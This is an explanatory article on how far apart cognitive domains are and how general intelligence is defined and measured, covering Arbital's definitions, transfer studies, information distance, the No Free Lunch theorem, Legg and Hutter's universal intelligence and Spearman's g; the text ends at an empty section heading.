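# Distances between cognitive domains and their relation to general intelligence

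## What it means for two cognitive domains to be close or far apart

A cognitive domain is a body of tasks and knowledge whose parts are more relevant to each other than to anything outside it. Chess, contract law and car design are examples. Two domains are close if an agent (a person, an animal or an AI system) that is good at one needs little further learning or modification to become good at the other, and far apart if it needs a great deal.

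In practice, the distance between two cognitive domains concerns how near an AI system that is very good at one is to being good at the other. In 2026, security worries led Anthropic to limit the release of its language model Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, writing software and breaking it are so close that a developer who trains a model to do the first gets much of the second as well. But language models are trained early on with an enormous amount of text, some of it about security flaws, so the step may have been short only because the model already knew a good deal about both subjects.

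### Separate domains and background knowledge

Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote many of the entries on Arbital, a former reference site that covered AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* defines X and Y as separate domains if an agent can learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. Arithmetic and bookkeeping therefore count as separate, because a child can learn arithmetic without ever seeing a ledger, even though nobody can learn bookkeeping without arithmetic. Unlike distance on a map, the distance between domains can depend on direction, since a bookkeeper already knows arithmetic but a child who knows arithmetic still has to learn bookkeeping.

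A second definition takes into account what the agent already knows. X is a distinct domain within a set of domains Z, relative to a background W, if an agent that has W can reason well about X using ideas and methods that connect mostly with each other and little with the rest of Z. Whether two domains count as distinct can therefore depend on the choice of W. Suppose that a person needs 10,000 hours to learn reading, writing and everyday reasoning, then 2,000 hours each for chemistry and law, which share nothing else. Counting from birth, a chemist who turns to law has already done 10,000 of the 12,000 hours a lawyer needs, so the domains look close. If W includes reading, writing and everyday reasoning, she has done none of the remaining 2,000 hours, so the domains look entirely distinct. Both descriptions are correct, and two people who seem to disagree about chemistry and law may only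 have chosen different backgrounds.

Distance also depends on the kind of agent. Arbital treats the tangling of two domains as relative to the class of algorithms that reason about them, so a pair can be close for people and far apart for language models, or the reverse. The distance also can't be inferred from how a mind divides into parts. *Are there cognitive realms?* points out that a domain concerns the things an agent deals with, and quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 view that computational subsystems map many-to-many to talents, and that talents and acquired expertise map many-to-many to competence in domains. A single domain may therefore need many subsystems, each of which may also serve many other domains.

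### Blue cars, Tic-Tac-Toe and the disputed cases

The easiest example of close domains in the Arbital entry is blue cars and red cars. For almost anything an agent might want to do with a blue car or predict about it, the simplest or most easily discovered method also works on a red car. Under most natural designs, an agent that can reason about blue cars is in nearly the same internal state as one that can reason about red cars, and it needs almost no further learning to reason about red cars too. The same is true of driving. A driver who can handle any blue car on any road must cope with a range of situations that nobody can list beforehand, and red cars present the same range, although the individual problems are never identical because the two sets of cars do not overlap and travel to different places.

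The one exception is that a designer could add a component solely to stop the agent from reasoning about red cars. The distance then grows only by the work needed to find and remove that component. Training a capable model to refuse certain requests is much the same, because the refusal adds an obstacle without otherwise moving the domains further apart.

Tic-Tac-Toe, by contrast, is far from everything else a person can do. Its nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, so a programmer can store the best move for every position in a table. A program using that table never loses, but nothing in the table helps with law or driving. The distance almost disappears in the other direction, since an adult who has never seen the game learns it in minutes. Programs can also master much harder games without general ability. Some people seriously predicted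 that superhuman play at Go would require general AI, but it did not.

Researchers are more likely to disagree about the cases in between, of which Arbital gives these:

- whether an AI that is good at designing cars would be very close to learning to design aeroplanes;
- whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with several competing definitions) with superhuman skill at designing cars, software included, would be at least as good as people at inventing mathematical proofs;
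- whether such a system would need to think about most of the facts and ideas required to understand and manipulate human psychology.

Aeroplanes look like the shortest step from cars, because the two share materials, engines and control systems. It is harder to judge how far away proofs are. An engineer who must guarantee that the brakes respond correctly to every combination of inputs reasons about all cases at once, much as a mathematician does, but engineers also get a long way by testing, which doesn't prove that the brakes will always work. Psychology seems the easiest to separate from car design. A car designer has to know how fast drivers react and what they overlook, but little of that would help anyone deceive a particular person. However, if a system learned from human writing, psychology may already be part of the background W, whether or not car design requires it.

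Arbital attributes much of this disagreement to how much credit people give to general intelligence. Some people think that, unless its design were weird, a superhuman car designer would use methods that also work on proofs with minor adaptation, so they will place the two domains close together. Others, more struck by the inability of superhuman chess programs to play Go, will suspect that humans apply general intelligence to everything because it is the only tool they have. On this view, a purpose-built engineer with no aptitude for proofs would be more efficient to build.

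Both positions depend heavily on what counts as a natural or straightforward design, which no experiment measures directly. The closest substitute is to look at which designs developers end up with when they want strong performance at low cost. This is informative, but the designs reflect the techniques available at the time.

### Three things that distance can mean

Even when people agree on the agent and the background, they may measure distance differently. The most common measure is whether scores rise and fall together. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults practise a set of cognitive tasks over about 100 daily sessions. Their results suggest that working memory and reasoning are close by this measure. Before the practice, performance on the working-memory tasks,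 which require people to hold and update information over short periods, correlated with reasoning on a separate paper test at between .82 and .96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These are estimates for the underlying abilities, corrected for measurement error.

Distance can also be measured by transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance at another. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) describes S.F., an amateur whom Chase and Ericsson studied. Over two years of practice, the number of digits S.F. could repeat back rose from seven to 79, while his span for letters stayed at seven. He was a long-distance runner and had learned to recode strings of digits as running times, which did not help with letters. The two tasks look almost identical, but they were far apart for the skill he had acquired.

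One can also ask whether either ability can exist without the other. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes a person's knowledge, who had severe difficulty with arithmetic facts but kept a sense of quantity and did outstandingly well at numerical Sudoku. This shows that a skill, once learned, can survive the loss of another, but not that the patient could have learned Sudoku without ever knowing the facts, which is the kind of separation Arbital's definition of separate domains concerns.

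These measurements can give three different results for the same pair of tasks. In a hypothetical school, half the pupils study Spanish for three years and half study Portuguese, and all of them then take reading tests in both languages. Each half averages 80 points in its own language and 30 in the other. If scores within each half vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the two tests is about −0.86, and a statistician who knew nothing about the languages might conclude that they compete with each other. If the Portuguese half then switch to Spanish and reach 80 points in six months instead of three years, the languages are close as measured by transfer. By the third measure they are separable, because before the switch every pupil could read one language but not the other. Another school that teaches both languages to every pupil could easily find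 a strong positive correlation between the same two tests.

Transfer is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of distance, because it shows how much a person who has learned one domain still has to learn in another. It also takes the most resources to measure, which helps explain why so much of the argument relies on correlations.

### General intelligence and the ideas people confuse with it

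General intelligence is a capacity to learn and perform in many domains, including ones nobody prepared the agent for. According to *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it comes in degrees and is judged more by how much an agent can learn than by how much it already knows. The page also acknowledges that no mature formal theory of generality exists.

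Breadth does not guarantee human-level performance. A mind could learn almost any subject and still do worse than people at all of them. It is also possible to match people on a fixed list of tasks without being broad, as a large bundle of specialist programs could do while being unable to handle a task outside the list. Writers often combine the two ideas. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, for example, quotes Nick Bostrom on machines with “enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board”.

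Universal intelligence is a far stronger notion. Legg and Hutter (2007) defined it in *Universal Intelligence* as an agent's expected success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can compute the score exactly. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very basic learning program. They left open whether a human would score especially high. In December 2025, Yann LeCun dismissed "general intelligence" as a name for human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*).

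The general factor, or g, describes differences among people, so it would vanish if everyone had exactly the same ability to learn, even though people would still have general intelligence. Scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, which psychologists call the positive manifold, and g is the single statistical variable that best accounts for this pattern. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that the meaning of g is still in dispute.

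### What each kind of evidence can measure

Correlations among people's scores show how abilities vary together in a particular population at a particular time, but not why. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling model, in which tests correlate because any two of them draw on some of the same basic processes, without a single general ability causing the correlations. Correlations can also change while the tasks stay the same. In the study by Schmiedek and colleagues, the correlation between working memory and reasoning fell to between .50 and .68 after the months of practice, and the drop was significant in two of the three versions of the tasks.

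The pattern across people may not hold within any individual, either. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* gives the example of typing. Good typists are both faster and more accurate than poor ones, yet each typist makes more errors on days when they type faster. Schmiedek and colleagues likewise found g much less prominent in individuals' day-to-day variation than in the differences between people. Correlations among AI models' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) require the same caution, and they also depend on which models developers have chosen to build and test.

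Training studies, in people or in AI models, measure distance in one direction for a learner with a given background. A skill may fail to transfer because of the method the learner happened to pick up, such as S.F.'s use of running times, so one failure cannot establish that two domains are far apart for every learner. Brain injuries show which established abilities can survive the loss of others. In a language model, an experimenter can disable chosen artificial neurons and see which abilities fail, as in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). This identifies the neurons a skill currently depends on, but not what the model had to learn first.

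Comparing humans with other apes can help show whether many abilities evolved together, but there are very few species to compare, and they differ in many ways at once. Working AI systems can show that particular combinations of abilities are possible. Deep Blue, for example, played superhuman chess but could not play even checkers. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, shows that the distance between domains can depend on what counts as the agent. Go and chess are far apart for the trained program, which could play only Go, but close together for the learning algorithm that produced it. If Anyone Builds It recounts that a variant of that algorithm went on to break records in chess and excel at Atari video games.

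## Mathematical definitions of distance and generality

If distance is how much more an agent must learn, measuring it requires a unit. Hours of practice vary between learners and mean little for a computer. Algorithmic information theory, which studies how briefly a program can describe something, uses bits instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. Legg and Hutter point out that a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A program that produces the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has to be about as long as the full list of results.

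K depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of a translator, whatever x is, because the translator can be put in front of the old program.

A skill can also be treated as an object if it is written down as a program or as the weights of a trained neural network. The conditional complexity K(Y|X) is then the length of the shortest program that produces skill Y given skill X as input. This program can reuse anything in X that also serves Y, so K(Y|X) is a natural measure of the additional information needed to get from X to Y.

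### The cost in each direction

Let X be bookkeeping and Y arithmetic, and suppose that K(X) = 100 bits, K(Y) = 40 bits and the shortest program for both together, K(X,Y), has 105 bits. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, use the rule that the information in a pair equals the information in one member plus whatever is still needed to produce the other:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), apart from a small correction.

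Arithmetic therefore takes 105 − 100 = 5 additional bits given bookkeeping, while bookkeeping takes 105 − 40 = 65 additional bits given arithmetic. The two skills share 100 + 40 − 105 = 35 bits, which is most of arithmetic but only about a third of bookkeeping. With numbers this small, the correction could exceed the 5 bits, but real skills would take far more bits and the subtraction would be the same.

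Background knowledge is easy to include, because the program can receive a background W as well as X. In the earlier example, chemistry greatly reduces the distance to law for a program that starts from nothing, but it saves no bits once W includes reading, writing and everyday reasoning.

Mathematicians usually require a distance to be the same in both directions. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* notes that K(Y|X) obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third object is never shorter) but fails on symmetry. Bennett and colleagues reject it as a distance because it would place every string close to the empty string, since a program that deletes its input is very short. Their information distance is the larger of the two costs:

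E(X,Y) = max{K(X|Y), K(Y|X)}.

For bookkeeping and arithmetic, the distance is 65 bits. Bennett and colleagues proved that, apart from a small correction, one program of this length is enough to convert either object into the other. For example, the strings 1100 and 1010 differ at the positions marked by 1s in 0110. Flipping those positions turns each string into the other, so the same instructions work both ways. *Information Distance Revisited (2018)* later confirmed that the program's length matches the distance up to a logarithmic correction, but found that a constant correction is not always enough.

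Information distance reflects any similarity that a program can exploit. A photograph and its negative differ at every point, so a count of differing points puts them as far apart as two pictures can be. Their information distance is tiny, because a short program can reverse every point. Bennett and colleagues showed that if any reasonable computable measure puts two objects close together, information distance does too, up to a constant.

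For cognitive domains, however, the symmetric distance omits important information, since a distance of 65 bits does not show that the bookkeeper has almost nothing left to learn. Program length also ignores computing time. The rules of chess fit into a short program, and another short program could find perfect play by searching every possible continuation. Perfect chess is therefore very close to the rules in bits, although no computer could finish the search. Someone who has just learned the rules would reasonably say that she has nearly everything left to learn.

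### Distance between learning tasks

*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) treats a task as a set of examples, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", rather than as a finished skill. Some of the set's complexity comes from the pattern that links photographs to labels, and some from irregularities that a learner could only memorise. If someone labels 10,000 photographs by tossing a coin, a program needs about 10,000 bits to reproduce the labels, even though there is no pattern to learn.

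To separate pattern from noise, Achille and colleagues look for the model p that minimises

L(p) + β × K(p),

where L(p) is the model's total error on the examples and K(p) is the model's own complexity. The number β sets how much error each extra bit of complexity must remove to be worth having. For the coin-toss labels, the simplest of the best models just gives both labels equal odds. The distance from task 1 to task 2 is then

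d(1→2) = max over p₁ of min over p₂ of K(p₂|p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ range over the simplest best models for each task. The minimum selects the solution to task 2 that is easiest to reach, while the maximum selects the least convenient starting point. A short distance therefore guarantees that every such solution to task 1 lies near some solution to task 2. If S.F.'s running times were among the best methods for remembering digits, that one method would be enough to put letters far away. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks (2018)* describes the same distance in words, as the additional structure a learner needs for the second task given a solution to the first.

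Nobody can compute any of these quantities exactly. To find K(x), one would have to run every program shorter than the best one found so far and see whether any of them produces x. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. The length of any program that produces x is an upper limit on K(x), and further searching can only lower that limit. *Normalized Information Distance (2008)* attributes the uncomputability of information distance to its universality, but adds that the theory leads to formulas that work in practice.

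The size of a compressed file is a common substitute for program length. To estimate K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, one compresses X alone, then X and Y together, and subtracts the first size from the second. Each size is an upper limit on the corresponding program length, but their difference can be too high or too low, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the compressor.

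For neural networks, Achille and colleagues measure the information in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A weight holds no information about the task if changing it doesn't affect the network's errors, and a lot if it must keep its exact value. Formally, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, to compare the distribution of the weights after training with a reference distribution chosen beforehand. The distance from task 1 to task 2 is the information in a network that handles both tasks minus the information in one that handles only task 1. The theoretical distance uses the same subtraction, but this version lacks some of its properties.

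Their estimates for image tasks are mostly what one would expect. It is easier to go from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories, to the handwritten digits of MNIST than the other way round. Reversing the colours in a set of clothing pictures, as in a photographic negative, produces a very similar task. But these tasks all involve sorting pictures into categories, so they are a much narrower test than car design and mathematical proof would be.

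A short distance between two tasks doesn't guarantee that a learner can transfer from one to the other either. Achille and colleagues cite an experiment in which the tasks were to classify a set of images and slightly blurred copies of them. The tasks are intuitively close, but a network trained on the blurred images could not be fine-tuned to handle the sharp ones. Their explanation is that ordinary training improves a network in small steps, and after the early training on blurred images, no series of such steps reached a good solution. They therefore treat the distance as a lower limit on the difficulty of transfer. The order in which a learner learns two domains can matter even if the domains have almost everything in common.

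### The No Free Lunch theorem

Each of these distances compares two tasks. Whether a single learner could be good at all tasks is a separate problem, and the best-known result about it is negative. A theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 shows that, averaged over all possible yes/no classification problems, every learner is right on exactly 50% of the examples it has not seen (described in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

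An example with three inputs shows why. The answer for each input is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the answers for the first two inputs and must predict the third. The table compares a learner that repeats the second answer with one that reverses it.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Repeats the second answer | Reverses the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
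| no | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |

Both rules are right for four of the eight functions, and no other rule can do better. Whatever the first two answers are, exactly two functions remain, which give different outputs for the third input. Any prediction is therefore right for exactly one of them.

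The No Free Lunch result depends on giving every function equal weight, so a function's known values provide no evidence about its other values. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved a related theorem without averaging over functions, showing that for every learner there is a task on which it very probably does badly but another learner makes no errors. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use No Free Lunch to argue against the notion of AGI.

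### Why real problems are easier

The standard reply is that the problems people care about are nothing like a random draw from all possible functions. Nearly all random strings are incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues give a formula showing that at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whatever their length. But when they used trained networks to compress the labels in image collections and ordinary tables of data, they saved far more space on most of the datasets than would be likely by chance.

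Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner built for one kind of data could learn from another. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small networks designed for photographs on the resulting pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, but the positions of the pixels in these pictures were arbitrary. The networks still predicted well, and the researchers attribute nearly all of this to a bias toward simple solutions.

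Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2, with random weights, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. This preference is useless on average across all possible sequences, but it helps whenever the true sequence is simple.

A general learner could avoid losing to a specialist on each task by containing many specialists and choosing among them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks whichever of 100 million models does best on 20,000 test examples, its error rate on new data will, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. Choosing a specialist therefore needs surprisingly little data, if one of the candidates is good and the new data resemble the test examples.

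The reply refutes the claim that No Free Lunch rules out broadly capable learners, but it shows less about distance. Two subjects can each be simple and still have no structure in common, in which case K(Y|X) is about as large as K(Y) and the learner must learn the second from scratch. People also collected the datasets because they expected to find a pattern in them. A short description also doesn't make a problem learnable for every system. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure, partly because they spend a limited amount of computation on each input.

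### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter built the same preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence. An agent π interacts with an environment μ, which sends it observations and rewards in response to its actions. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π,μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments of this kind. V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about one in a million, so full marks in the former are worth as much as full marks in 1,024 of the latter.

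Environments must be weighted unequally, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. The first four numbers don't rule out 58, and an agent that chose between such rules at random would be in the same position as the learners in the table.

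Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Another agent can still do better than AIXI in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Answering "yes" earns the note, except in the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. By then a sensible player has learned to answer "yes", while someone who never noticed the pattern may answer "no" and survive.

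*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues gives some support to favouring simple environments, but not specifically to halving the weight for each extra bit. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching to a language that shortens the description of chess by 20 bits multiplies the weight of chess by about a million. Legg and Hutter expect the ranking of highly capable agents to change little between simple languages, but acknowledge that they have no elegant solution.

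One suggested way to estimate the universal intelligence score is to generate environments at random, test the agent in each, and weight the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) takes up the problem and describes getting from the definition to a practical test as "not straightforward". Even a good estimate would reveal little about an agent's ability in law or car design, because nearly all of the score comes from environments simpler than most games. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of at most 2^(−1000), and any realistic description of a courtroom would be much longer.

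### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Universal intelligence scores an agent on the reward it earns, regardless of how it became able to earn it. A program with the right strategy built in does at least as well as one that works it out. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that distinguishes between the two. As quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, it defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalization difficulty.

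Priors are what the system has before it starts on a task, and experience is what it gets while learning. Suppose two programs learn to play a card game equally well, one after 100 games and the other after a million. The faster learner is more efficient, unless its programmer supplied most of the strategy. Chollet's priors have the same role as the background W in Arbital's definition.

Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the test goes beyond what the practice supplied. Suppose a skill takes 100 bits to describe. If the simplest rule that fits the practice examples contains 90 of those bits, the learner has to find only the other 10, but if the rule contains 20, the learner has to find 80. Without a correction for this difficulty, a system that practised on near copies of the test questions would look as intelligent as one that had to work out something new.

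Learning speed matters in Legg and Hutter's measure because an agent that learns sooner usually collects more reward. They exclude computational efficiency, arguing that a rat with human learning ability would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Chollet's definition is more closely related to the distance between domains because it concerns what a system still has to learn. It is also harder to apply because it requires measuring everything the system already knows.

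### How much an agent can do and how evenly

An agent can get a high total score by doing well on many tasks or very well on a few. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that each average 0.8 on five tasks. The first scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the second scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The first agent seems more general, and its scores have a variance of 0.002, compared with 0.16 for the second.

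Variance alone is a poor measure, however, because tasks differ in difficulty and any agent of limited ability should fail the hardest ones. Hernández-Orallo therefore treats an agent as general if it succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. Let s(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent can do. Its capability C is the area under this curve, and m is the same area with each point multiplied by its difficulty:

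C = ∫ s(h) dh, m = ∫ h × s(h) dh, generality = 1 / √(2m − C²).

The square root is the spread of the agent's successes, which is zero if they stop abruptly at one level of difficulty. The agents in this table have the same capability but very different generality.

| What the agent can do | Capability | m | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every task up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 | infinite |
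| half the tasks at each level up to 20 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| a quarter of the tasks at each level up to 40 | 10 | 200 | 17.3 | 0.058 |

An agent can become more capable without becoming less general. If the first agent improved until it could do every task up to difficulty 14, its capability would be 14 and its spread would still be zero. Hernández-Orallo uses this to explain how a creature with limited resources can have general intelligence. Such a creature cannot be good at everything, but two easy tasks may take fewer resources than one hard one, so it can often do better by covering the easy tasks broadly.

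Unlike g, this score describes a single agent and needs no population, except perhaps to establish how difficult the tasks are. As Hernández-Orallo points out, a person's g score does not show whether they systematically fail at a particular group of tasks.

The main weakness of this measure is that it depends on how difficulty is defined. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers, which people find very hard, but cannot name a colour, which they find easy, so its successes are scattered across a scale of human difficulty. If every task it can do were instead ranked as easier than every task it cannot, its generality would be infinite. The same is true of any agent, so the score is informative only if the difficulty scale is fixed independently of the agent being tested. Hernández-Orallo suggests basing difficulty on the minimum resources needed to find a solution, but researchers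 can again only approximate this quantity.

### What is left to measurement

The mathematics shows that no agent can be best at every possible problem, and that the distance between two domains depends on the learner and what it already knows. The theorems above do not determine how far car design is from mathematical proof, and they are consistent with both sides of that dispute.

The theorems also don't determine how much structure human cognitive domains share, or whether ordinary training can exploit it. It took an experiment to show that a network failed to generalize from blurred to sharp images. Researchers likewise have to test actual learners to find out how far apart real domains are. The oldest and largest body of such evidence is people's scores on mental tests.

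## Correlations among people's test scores and the explanations of g

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman investigated whether abilities that look different have anything in common. At a village school, he tested how finely children could distinguish musical tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with three people's ratings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38.

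At a preparatory school for boys he had examination results in several subjects, a ranking in music, and his own test of pitch, in which the boys had to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He observed these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
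| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

"English" covers all the boys' lessons in English, including history and geography. The correlations mostly fall from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this regular decline a hierarchy and took it as a sign that one common factor connected all the abilities.

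### How one factor produces a whole table

Suppose that a test score has two parts, one that depends on a factor g and one that has nothing to do with g or with any other test. The test's loading is its correlation with g. Since g is the only thing that connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore give

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

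Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Here the loading of the first test is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9. With only three tests this proves very little, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test gives the theory a chance to fail. If its loading is 0.6, it correlates with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. There are now six correlations but only four loadings, and the correlations must satisfy

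0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56,

because each product contains every loading exactly once. All three come to 0.3024. The corresponding products for classics, French, English and maths in Spearman's table are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. They are close but not equal, as one would expect from a small group of boys even if the theory were exactly right.

Variance is the standard measure of how much scores differ, and the square of the correlation between two tests gives the share of variance in one that the other accounts for. French and English marks correlate at 0.67, so the English marks account for about 45% of the variance in the French marks (0.67² ≈ 0.45) and leave about 55% unexplained. People sometimes misread the correlation itself as the percentage explained, which would be 67% here.

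*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a commentary on the early disputes about g, distinguishes the two figures. If every mark consisted of a common part and a separate part in the same proportions, the common part would make up 67% of the variance in each mark. But an English mark measures the common part imperfectly, so it cannot fully predict that part.

### Spearman's correction for error

Inaccurate measurement lowers correlations. To correct for this, Spearman divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the typical correlation within the groups. For example, two kinds of Latin work correlated with two kinds of French work at an average of 0.59. The Latin pair correlated with each other at 0.66 and the French pair at 0.71, so the corrected correlation is 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86. Squaring this gives 74%, so the other 26% of what each pair has in common is specific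 to that language.

When he compared the gradings of intelligence with the sensory tests in the same way, the corrected correlation was about 1. He concluded that what the various kinds of intelligence have in common is identical to what the senses have in common. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have, since both were shooting at the same bands. The formula can therefore remove random error, but the check does not establish that all mental tests measure the same thing.

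Spearman's evidence was also weaker than he believed. The chief correlation at the preparatory school came from the 22 boys who took music lessons. Their pitch discrimination correlated at 0.68 with their overall school performance, but with so few boys, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.86. Spearman then raised the correlation to 0.87 to correct for measurement error, although he had tested pitch only once and had to guess the size of that error.

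### The strength of the pattern and the hierarchy of abilities

Later researchers confirmed the positive correlations on a much larger scale. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes this pattern, called the positive manifold, as robust across a variety of populations and cognitive tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which is mainly about AI models, reports that in studies of people, the first principal component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of tests. This component is closely related to a general factor. If ten tests all correlated with each other at 0.5, this component would account for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55% of the variance. If they did not correlate at all, it would account for only 10%, which is one test's share.

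Researchers have also compared the g from independently designed batteries, or sets of tests. Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95 between them. This is good evidence that g does not depend on one particular choice of tests, but it is weak evidence about why test scores correlate. Suppose that two batteries have 20 tests each and that any two tests, from the same battery or from different ones, correlate at 0.5. The two total scores then correlate at 20 × 0.5 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95, whatever causes the tests to correlate.

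Part of the remaining variance reflects abilities narrower than g. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. An article in The Psychologist gives verbal ability, spatial ability, memory and speed of processing as examples of the middle level. Two vocabulary tests correlate through g, verbal ability and knowledge of words, while a vocabulary test and a test of mentally rotating shapes correlate mainly through g. The hierarchy therefore shows roughly which domains are close, if closeness means how strongly people's scores rise and fall together.

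### The difference between a statistic and a cause

Researchers who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about what g is. Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish between g as a statistic that summarises the positive correlations, which is well established, and g as something in people that causes them, which is much more controversial.

Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's most persistent critic, suggested in a passage that Tredoux quotes that a factor might be no more real than an index of the cost of living. Such an index summarises the prices of bread, rent and fuel, but a rise in the index does not make bread more expensive. By contrast, a rise in a room's temperature does cause all the thermometers in it to rise. In 1904 Spearman wrote of a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later investigation.

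### A single underlying cause

The most direct explanation is that every mental test depends to some extent on one quantity, and people who have more of it do better on all the tests. Spearman thought of this quantity as mental energy. Van der Maas and colleagues list more recent candidates, including the speed or efficiency of information processing, working memory, brain size and neural plasticity (the capacity of nerve cells to change their connections). They accept that these play a major role in intelligence, but none is generally accepted as the single cause of g. According to Tredoux, brain size correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults, which would account for about 16% of the variance in intelligence.

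A single cause is still possible even though the known candidates fall short. But the single-cause theory makes few definite predictions until its supporters say what the cause is, and they can always propose another when a candidate fails.

### Many small elements

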